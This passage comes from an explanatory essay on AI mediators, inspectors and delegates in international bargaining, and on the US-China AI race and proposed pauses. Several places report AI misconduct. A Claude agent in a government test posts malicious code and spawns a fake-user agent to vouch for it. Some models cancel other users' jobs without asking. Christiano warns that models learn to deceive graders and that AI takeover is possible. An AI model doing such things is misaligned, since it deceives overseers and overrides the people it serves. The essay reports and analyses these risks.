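A subsidy can give both sides a reason to be honest. Suppose the rival pays only what the base is worth to the owner, and the owner receives what the closure is worth to the rival. Neither can improve its own price by lying. But the owner then receives more than the rival pays, and somebody has to make up the difference, which averages one-sixth. The textbook chapter *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* explains that each side will be honest only if it gets the whole gain from the deal, but the deal produces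 that gain only once. Outsiders sometimes pay. After Camp David, the United States gave both Egypt and Israel billions of dollars in aid, which an AI mediator could not have offered.

Without a subsidy, an AI mediator can overcome the limit only if it can check what the parties tell it. If it could confirm how much each side valued the deal, it could propose a price halfway between the two values whenever a deal was worthwhile, and the parties would share the entire gain. A government might let a secure system read budgets and maintenance records that it would never show a rival. But how much a base matters to a president depends partly on fears and plans that no file records, and officials could falsify the files, as they could for an AI inspector. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading an AI mediator, and aims for designs that make this rare.

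This difficulty was mostly absent from the trials. Hale and Gratch gave their mediators both sides' preferences, and the people who used the Habermas Machine had little to gain by lying about their opinions. Good results under these conditions are weak evidence about talks in which both governments have reasons to bluff.

The theorem has exceptions that matter for nuclear weapons. If both sides know that the base is worth at most 0.4 to its owner and that closing it is worth at least 0.6 to the rival, both always gain from a deal at a fixed price of 0.5. Avoiding a nuclear war is more like this case, because almost any settlement is better than war.

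Negotiating several issues as a package can also help. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) studies the problem for several assets at once and mentions international agreements as an example. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that the loss shrinks towards zero as negotiators link a growing number of similar but independent issues, because nobody can plausibly claim that all of them are vital. Human negotiators struggle to keep track of hundreds of linked issues, so an AI mediator may be most useful here.

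### Handing the decision to a mediator

A good proposal does not solve a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would still do better by breaking the agreement. A mediator can solve it if the parties let it act for them. Suppose two states may each hand over the decision whether to arm. If both do so, the mediator shows restraint for both. If only one does, the mediator arms for that one. With the points from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, one state's results are:

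| | Rival delegates | Rival arms by itself | Rival restrains by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State delegates** | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| **State arms by itself** | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| **State restrains by itself** | 0 | 0 | 3 |

If the rival delegates, a state gets 3 by delegating too and only 1 by arming on its own. If the rival does not delegate, the state does just as well by delegating as by arming. Delegating is therefore never the worse choice, and neither state needs to trust the other's intentions. Game theorists call the outcome where both delegate a mediated equilibrium. The outcome where both arm on their own is also stable, because neither state has a reason to change unless it thinks the other might delegate.

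In the table, delegation is final. If a state could instead secretly take back control and arm while the mediator was still restraining its rival, it would get 4 points if nobody noticed in time and 1 if the mediator noticed and armed for the rival. If the chance of being noticed is *q*, taking back control yields 4 − 3*q* points on average, which is less than the 3 points for continuing to delegate only if *q* is above one-third. Delegation is therefore more credible for missile silos, which take years to build and which satellites can photograph, than for anything a state can do in an hour.

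Companies keep contracts partly because a court can seize their property, but no court can do that to a great power. Whoever controls the building that houses the mediator's computer can also cut off its electricity. This would do limited damage, because both states would go back to arming and get a payoff of 1 each, which is already the penalty for leaving. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report relied on similar reasoning when it spread the international authority's plants among countries.

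A hidden fault would be much more dangerous, because the machine might keep restraining one side while the other armed. As with an AI inspector, neither state could be sure it had found every flaw in the program. If the two states built and ran separate copies, and stayed bound only while both copies gave the same result, a flaw in one would end the agreement without leaving either side exposed. A flaw in both could still leave one side exposed, and the copies could end a good agreement by accident.

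No government is likely to let a machine decide whether to build nuclear weapons. It is more realistic for governments to delegate narrower decisions, and this does not have to involve AI. For example, the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, so none of them has to be bound while another stays out. But this rule also lets any one of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect, and several have.

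Money is easier to hand over than weapons. In 1981 Iran released 52 American hostages after the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, under the control of Algeria's central bank. The two governments also set up a tribunal in The Hague, with $1 billion in a separate account to pay successful American claims. Forethought's arbitrator would automate an arrangement like this. It would decide faster and more cheaply who should get the money, but somebody else would still have to hold it, just as Iran and the United States needed a bank and a go-between that both could accept.

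### One agent or many

If governments, companies and individuals all send AI delegates to bargain for them, the delegates will have to coordinate with one another. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) found that AI agents often do this badly. They compared one agent serving all the users with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios where the users had to share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could message one another. The first two rows show the share of the best possible result that the agents achieved, and the third shows how often they both booked an urgent patient in time and rebooked the patient they displaced.

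| Task | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing a computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Merging software changes before a deadline** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The requests competed only mildly and left room for compromise, so conflicting interests explain little of the gap. One cause was that agents left the work to others. When the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Some other companies' models instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking, four to seven times per run.

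Some messages also arrived too late to matter. In one task, agents placed a group food order or booked a trip, and one user had made a special request. The request reached the agent placing the order at least 94 per cent of the time, but the agent read it before ordering only 47 to 67 per cent of the time.

Simple rules restored much of the lost performance. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed food orders and bookings, Opus 5 teams honoured the special request 73 per cent of the time if the software stopped them from ordering while they had unread messages, compared with 46 per cent if nothing changed. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate to 95 per cent, above the single agent's 84 per cent. A team leader helped with the computing budget, but not with the food orders. Separate agents can therefore do as well as a single agent with the right procedure,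 but somebody has to work out which procedure the task needs.

A single agent also has the advantage of seeing every request in full, which hostile governments would not allow. Each will want its own delegate. The better lesson for them is to agree on procedure before the delegates start, including a rule that neither delegate can commit its government until it has read the other's latest message.

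Delegates that run on the same model can also fail because they tend to make the same choices. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to spread their requests to complete eight jobs. Schelling's players benefited when everyone thought of Grand Central Station, but these agents needed a reason to choose differently. With identical instructions, groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.0 jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number and fell to 5.1 when all nine received the same number.

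Similar delegates may also misrepresent the people they serve. In *HABERMOLT*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) set up a public website where AI delegates debate while their users are away. Opinions that the delegates wrote from memory resembled one another more (average similarity 0.75) than those they wrote after interviewing the user on the topic (0.65). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Knowing more about a user did not make a delegate's opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from interviews. Still, two governments using the same model could think their delegates had found common ground when the delegates had only repeated what the model tends to write.

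### Bias and legitimacy

A mediator can be biased even if it only proposes terms that both parties would accept. In the earlier war example, both states preferred peace if state A received between 50 and 70 of the 100 points at stake. A mediator that always proposed 68 would give A almost all the benefit of avoiding war and leave B only slightly better off than if it had fought. If the mediator came from a company in A's country, B would have good reason to suspect such bias.

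The parties could run the same case twice with the countries' names swapped and check whether the proposed split reversed. This would expose the kind of bias between countries that the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark found, but not a preference for one side's style of argument. Hale and Gratch warn that language models may take an overly Western view of disputes between cultures. Using two mediators, one from each side, would help the parties notice such a slant, but they would still have to reconcile the two proposals.

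Fairness also depends on the mediator's goal. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, discuss rules that range from giving everyone's satisfaction equal weight to considering only the least satisfied person. Suppose three people would rate their satisfaction with one draft at 9, 9 and 2, and with another at 6, 6 and 5. Equal weighting favors the first draft because its total is higher, while the second is better for the least satisfied person. More computing power cannot settle which is right, but designers can at least make the rule public and let the parties choose it.

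Other critics object to treating agreement as the goal. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises their complaint that maximising approval turns consensus into a product, hides conflicts of values and leaves people unable to tell whose views shaped the wording. BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* calls for AI that supports the human relationships in deliberation. Zaghouani proposes letting participants trace each clause to the contributions behind it, challenge wording that misrepresents them, and make the final decision themselves.

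Treaties already meet the last of these conditions, because governments sign them and many legislatures have to approve them. Text written by an AI mediator might fail at the approval stage, because a minister who cannot explain why a clause is there will find it hard to defend before a hostile legislature. Leaders also get to know one another by negotiating, and may need those relationships in a later crisis. They would keep this benefit if they did the talking themselves while the AI mediator looked for trades they had missed.

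### Collusion and coups

The same tools can help a few people cooperate against everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues point out that companies can cooperate to fix prices, and that a state able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. Forethought worries about AI companies colluding against the public and about small groups plotting coups.

A coup is a coordination problem, so AI that helps people reach agreements could also help plotters. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly want to be on the winning side, which is why plotters try to capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Suppose ten colonels would each join a coup only if at least seven others did. Today, a colonel who asks the others risks arrest. A confidential AI mediator could collect secret pledges and reveal them only once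 there were eight. It could also help eight colonels agree to refuse an illegal order.

Dafoe and colleagues argue that large and widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will probably do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part, whereas gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out when everyone has them. They think leaders with nuclear weapons are more careful with one another, and that this is why the weapons have not led to more destruction. That example is weak, since eighty years without nuclear war are also compatible with a substantial yearly risk. The argument also depends on the tools for cooperation being widely shared, because a government or company that had them first could use them before anyone else could respond.

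A provider could refuse to serve plotters only by reading conversations it had promised to keep secret. A safer approach is to keep the talks confidential and publish any commitment they produce. This would suit most arms control, since the people who verify a treaty limit have to know it, but leaders in a crisis sometimes insist on keeping the commitment itself secret, as Kennedy did about withdrawing missiles from Turkey.

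## 2023 to 2026: the race to build AI as a coordination problem of its own

The companies that could build AI mediators and inspectors are rivals, and so are the governments behind them. In 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an international body to oversee the most advanced AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear sites. No such body exists yet. People who want to slow AI down disagree about whether rivalry causes the danger or only makes it worse.

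### Would AI be dangerous without a race?

Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent the method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth while nobody, not even an American president, can stop them.

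The argument does not depend on rivalry, because a single world laboratory that used the same training methods would face the same problem. Developers reward a model for answers that score well, and a capable model may learn to deceive the grader when that also scores well. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who introduced the lectures, added that being intelligent is very different from wanting what people want. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts one of Christiano's examples, from a British government test of Anthropic's Claude. A Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site to complete its task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the code.

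Christiano's estimates of AI risk have risen quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026). By mid-November he put the risk of a takeover in the next year at about 10 per cent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He calls such figures subjective, and so large a change in two months suggests they are not very stable. But he had a reason to raise his estimate, because in his view AI had made more progress in mathematics in October than the field had made in the previous decade.

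Others blame competition. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a race among developers who want, or say they want, to slow down and spend more on safety, but fear being overtaken. Bess made a similar argument about nations. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, applies the argument to Anthropic, which says it competes at the frontier partly to spread good safety practices. In thezvi's view, competing there also encourages its rivals to race.

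The two sides overlap more than they seem to, since both would like AI development to slow down. Christiano thinks there would be about a 50% chance of a takeover if developers built AI as fast as they could, and rivalry gives them a strong reason to do so. He also sees a risk in not using AI while other companies and nations do, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

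*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), by the economist Li Gan, models a scenario that helps separate the danger of AI itself from the danger of rivalry. In it, a single country developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. If two countries race, the chance is 80 per cent, so rivalry adds little directly. But a country without a foreign rival could slow down until the risk was only 6 per cent. With a rival racing behind it, it would lose its lead after about 14 months at that pace. The lowest risk it could reach at a steady pace while staying ahead is 57 per cent. In this scenario, most of the danger comes from the technology, and rivalry matters mainly because it stops a country from slowing down enough to avoid most of that danger. The 75 per cent is an assumption, though, and someone who thinks that no amount of extra time would make AI controllable would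 expect much less from slowing down.

The disagreement matters more for using AI as a remedy. If competition is the cause, tools that help rivals reach agreement address it directly. If ordinary training produces deceptive systems, an AI inspector or mediator might also be deceptive and report whatever earns it a good score. AI would then be safest to use where people can check the results, such as for finding new data centres in satellite photographs.

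### How AI compares with nuclear weapons

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Five differences affect whether agreements are likely to work:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Visibility** | Satellites can count silos and large plants | Large data centres are visible, but a trained model is a file that people can copy |
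| **Number of actors** | Nine states | Two leading countries, each with several competing companies |
| **Civilian use** | Power stations need some of the same materials and plants | The same model can help with office work and with a cyberattack |
| **Speed of change** | New missiles take years | New models appear every few months |
| **Length of a lead** | The American monopoly lasted four years | About six months, and it could grow or disappear |

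Critics of the comparison emphasise that AI is mostly software, which is hard to monitor, and that private companies develop it. Supporters reply that advanced chips could be controlled as uranium is, because they are physical objects and only a few firms can make them. But unlike uranium, chips do not give off radiation that a detector could find, and controlling them does not help once somebody has stolen a finished model.

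The number of companies is a bigger obstacle to a voluntary pause than to a treaty. If Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit, each could impose it on its own companies by law. AI's civilian uses are a harder problem. A state that gave up nuclear weapons could still use reactors for electricity, whereas a limit on AI also delays medicines, software and profits.

AI has also had no disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. But Finke notes that leading AI figures from the United States and China signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war. That is a better start than the nuclear age had, when people disagreed over whether the bomb threatened humanity, although the signatories do not control either government.

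The length of a country's lead in AI may matter most. China's best models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not learn from American progress. If followers can always copy, no lead will last, and Bohr's argument for sharing control early applies again. But if AI starts to improve itself quickly, six months could be decisive, and neither side would want to risk falling behind.

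Nuclear rivals also reached a point where more bombs added little, because each could already destroy the other. AI has no obvious equivalent. Hatz describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues to create one. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each power would deter the other from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI infrastructure. But a government might have to strike before it was sure what its rival was building, which would bring back the fear of surprise attack.

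Hatz argues that comparing AI to nuclear weapons is useful even where the comparison fails, because it shows which nuclear methods will not transfer. According to one of the reviewed works, the Soviet rejection of the Baruch Plan shows that rivals will consider a deal unfair if it locks in one country's advantage. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and recommends that the United States be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal.

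### A pause that becomes harder to keep

Gan uses a model to test a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040.

The model has a leader and a follower six months behind. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. This delay gives the leader some time to respond if the follower secretly breaks a mutual pause.

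The time needed to catch up shrinks even if both countries obey. They have stopped improving their AI but keep installing chips, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a country has 16 times as much after two years. In the model, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme's own research would run four times as fast as at the start. Learning from the leader does not speed up in the same way, so the catch-up time falls only by about half, from 12 months to 5.7.

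The two countries' choices form a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1 if both race. A country gets 3.2 if it breaks the pause and its rival does not respond in time, and the rival then gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1. With a chance *q* of being caught in time, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − *q*) + *q* = 3.2 − 2.2*q*.

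This is less than 2.5 only if *q* is above about 32 per cent. Reaching that figure in 6 months takes twice as much monitoring as reaching it in 12. Each country gains 1.5 points from a pause (2.5 instead of 1), so it will not accept monitoring that takes away more than that.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, in points | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
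| **0** | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| **6** | 10.3 | 1.01 | Yes |
| **12** | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| **18** | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| **24** | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The loss from monitoring reaches 1.5 points at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. If that loss were half as large throughout, cooperation could last until month 31.8, when the follower would need 3.4 months. By then, the planned three-year pause would end before a cheat could catch up. If the loss were twice as large, cooperation would require a catch-up time of at least 13.8 months. The follower needs only 12 on the first day, so the countries would never agree to pause.

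### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the points and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The model also assumes that inspectors make every discovery public and never raise a false alarm. It includes the money spent on monitoring but not the exposure of secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider a central obstacle to arms control.

Another assumption is that a follower that cheats wins as soon as it overtakes the paused leader. In Gan's simulation, a leader that waited out the three years would still reach the final stage of AI first. The model also fixes the follower's response time to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months. If growing computing power shortens that time too, cooperation may end at month 12.4. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no pause would be possible at the original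 monitoring cost.

The points in the game imply a lower risk than the scenario does. When Gan uses the scenario's 80 per cent risk for a race, a leader that catches a rival cheating would rather keep waiting than start racing, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation lasts only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Cooperation is also brief if full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk, because the countries gain less from a pause, which then lasts only a few days.

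A treaty can become harder to keep even if nobody breaks it, because the ability to break it grows. This general lesson is more convincing than any of the dates. The five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. In that example, sharing verified safety research would extend cooperation to month 25.5 by making the pause more valuable. Limiting new chips as well would address the problem more directly, since Gan assumes the treaty doesn't limit the growth of computing power. It would also cost more, because ordinary customers use the same chips.

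### Checking a deal, and ending it

Verification may be less of an obstacle than critics of the nuclear comparison suggest. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made pessimistic assumptions and still concluded that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology. For work in data centres, they describe a scheme that could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Each country would install special-purpose monitoring hardware, and both countries would check a shared data centre that could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

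They are much less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed inspection faces severe political obstacles. The data-centre scheme would also have to overcome Daley's objection that records can become more revealing as analysis improves. A shared data centre helps only if both sides trust that its hardware has no hidden way of leaking those records.

A deal also needs terms for ending its restrictions. Finke examined earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for lifting its restrictions once it had succeeded. Finke's proposal assumes that the NATO countries and China limit the computing power used to train any one model. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions under which it would be safe to raise the limit. If the members could not agree on these conditions, they could extend the agreement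 by two years or end it.

A member could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members would have time to leave and stay ahead. An announced exit is less dangerous than a secret breach, because everyone can respond at once. But a fixed end date might cause a rush, because companies that expected the agreement to end could spend its last year stockpiling chips and ideas.

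### What companies and governments have tried

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment with human aims (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that sets one company back may barely slow the field, because its rivals are free to continue.

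The delay could still have reassured rivals, as a sacrifice can in an assurance problem, but only if they could see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. It also gives some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in an October filing to investors, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

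ChinaTalk argues that the United States might not need an agreement with China to slow down. Limits on computing power would probably use up only part of the American lead, partly because Chinese laboratories would have fewer American advances to learn from. In Gan's model, the leader could also pause alone, but for no more than 12 months.

Between governments, statements about AI have gone further than written commitments:

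| When (2026) | What the governments said | Form |
|---|---|---|
| **September** | The United States and China would set up an AI safety channel | Announcement |
| **November, Shenzhen** | The United States, China and Russia would discuss nuclear risks, including those from AI | Joint declaration |
| **November, Shenzhen** | The United States and China would cooperate more on AI | China's written summary |
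| **November, Shenzhen** | People should take part in military decisions that use AI | US Treasury Secretary's interview |

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported the September agreement. The channel could help during an accident, as the nuclear hotline was meant to, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

After the Shenzhen talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. In the same interview, he described the agreement more narrowly, as covering any "major military operation", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Those are very different promises, because armies make thousands of small decisions a day. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any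 of the written statements released after the talks.

The Chinese version is vaguer. China's summary promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Three days before the summit, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The talks may lead to an agreement, but so far they have not restrained the race.

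### Can AI help to restrain its own race?

Rivals might need very capable AI to reach and verify an agreement to restrain the AI race, but be able to get it only by racing. This problem is most serious for AI inspectors that read secret records and AI delegates that negotiate over vital interests, because they need to be trustworthy as well as capable. If Christiano is right about training, a faster race might produce inspectors that are better at deceiving the people who check them.

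Waiting for better tools is also dangerous. In Gan's scenario, developers working at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists, and three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. Governments that waited for the best possible mediator would reach the most dangerous period without a deal.

Much of the work can begin with what already exists. AI can search satellite images and help negotiators look for trades, and Harack and colleagues' scheme for data centres depends more on hardware and political effort than on smarter models. During a pause, both countries would also keep all the AI they had built before it, and could use it to make monitoring cheaper.

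In Gan's main example, the cost of monitoring would have to fall by about 17 per cent by month 24, and by 39 per cent by month 31.8, to keep cooperation worthwhile. Existing AI might achieve this, for example by sorting inspection records. But it could also help a cheat hide a secret programme or run it more efficiently, so the benefit depends on whether AI helps inspectors more than it helps the people they inspect. The circularity is therefore a reason to start with agreements that current tools can verify, rather than to keep racing until better tools arrive.

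### One winner instead of an agreement

AI might also end the rivalry by making one country or company so powerful that nobody could compete with it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that international cooperation may be unnecessary if the United States keeps its lead through strict chip export controls and very strong security for its models. A secure leader could be careful without falling behind, which is why the risk in Gan's scenario is so much lower without a foreign rival.

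Gan's most hopeful results for a mutual pause also depend on something like this. Gan assumes that the first country to reach the final stage of AI ends the danger from the other's programme, perhaps by intervening against it. On that assumption, a two-year mutual pause reduces the risk of catastrophe to 7 per cent, but the risk is 79 per cent if the other country completes its own programme.

But a rival that expected to become powerless would have the motive for preventive war that Fearon described, and the coming shift in power could be larger than in any of his examples. Nuclear retaliation would make open war a terrible choice, so sabotage is more likely at first. Having the best AI would not by itself end nuclear deterrence, because the winner of the race would still have to find its rival's missile submarines or accept that the rival could destroy its cities.

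It may also be unclear what winning means. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who studies China, distinguishes three races in the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026): to build the most capable models, to spread AI through the home economy, and to spread it abroad. A country could lead in one of these races while losing another.

Trying to win the race would require moving at a speed that both sides of the dispute consider dangerous. If Christiano and Hinton are right, an AI system might end up dominant instead of the country that built it. Even a country that stayed in control could not credibly promise to treat others well, because nobody would be strong enough to hold it to the promise. Its victory would end the race, but the losers could be much worse off than under an agreement.
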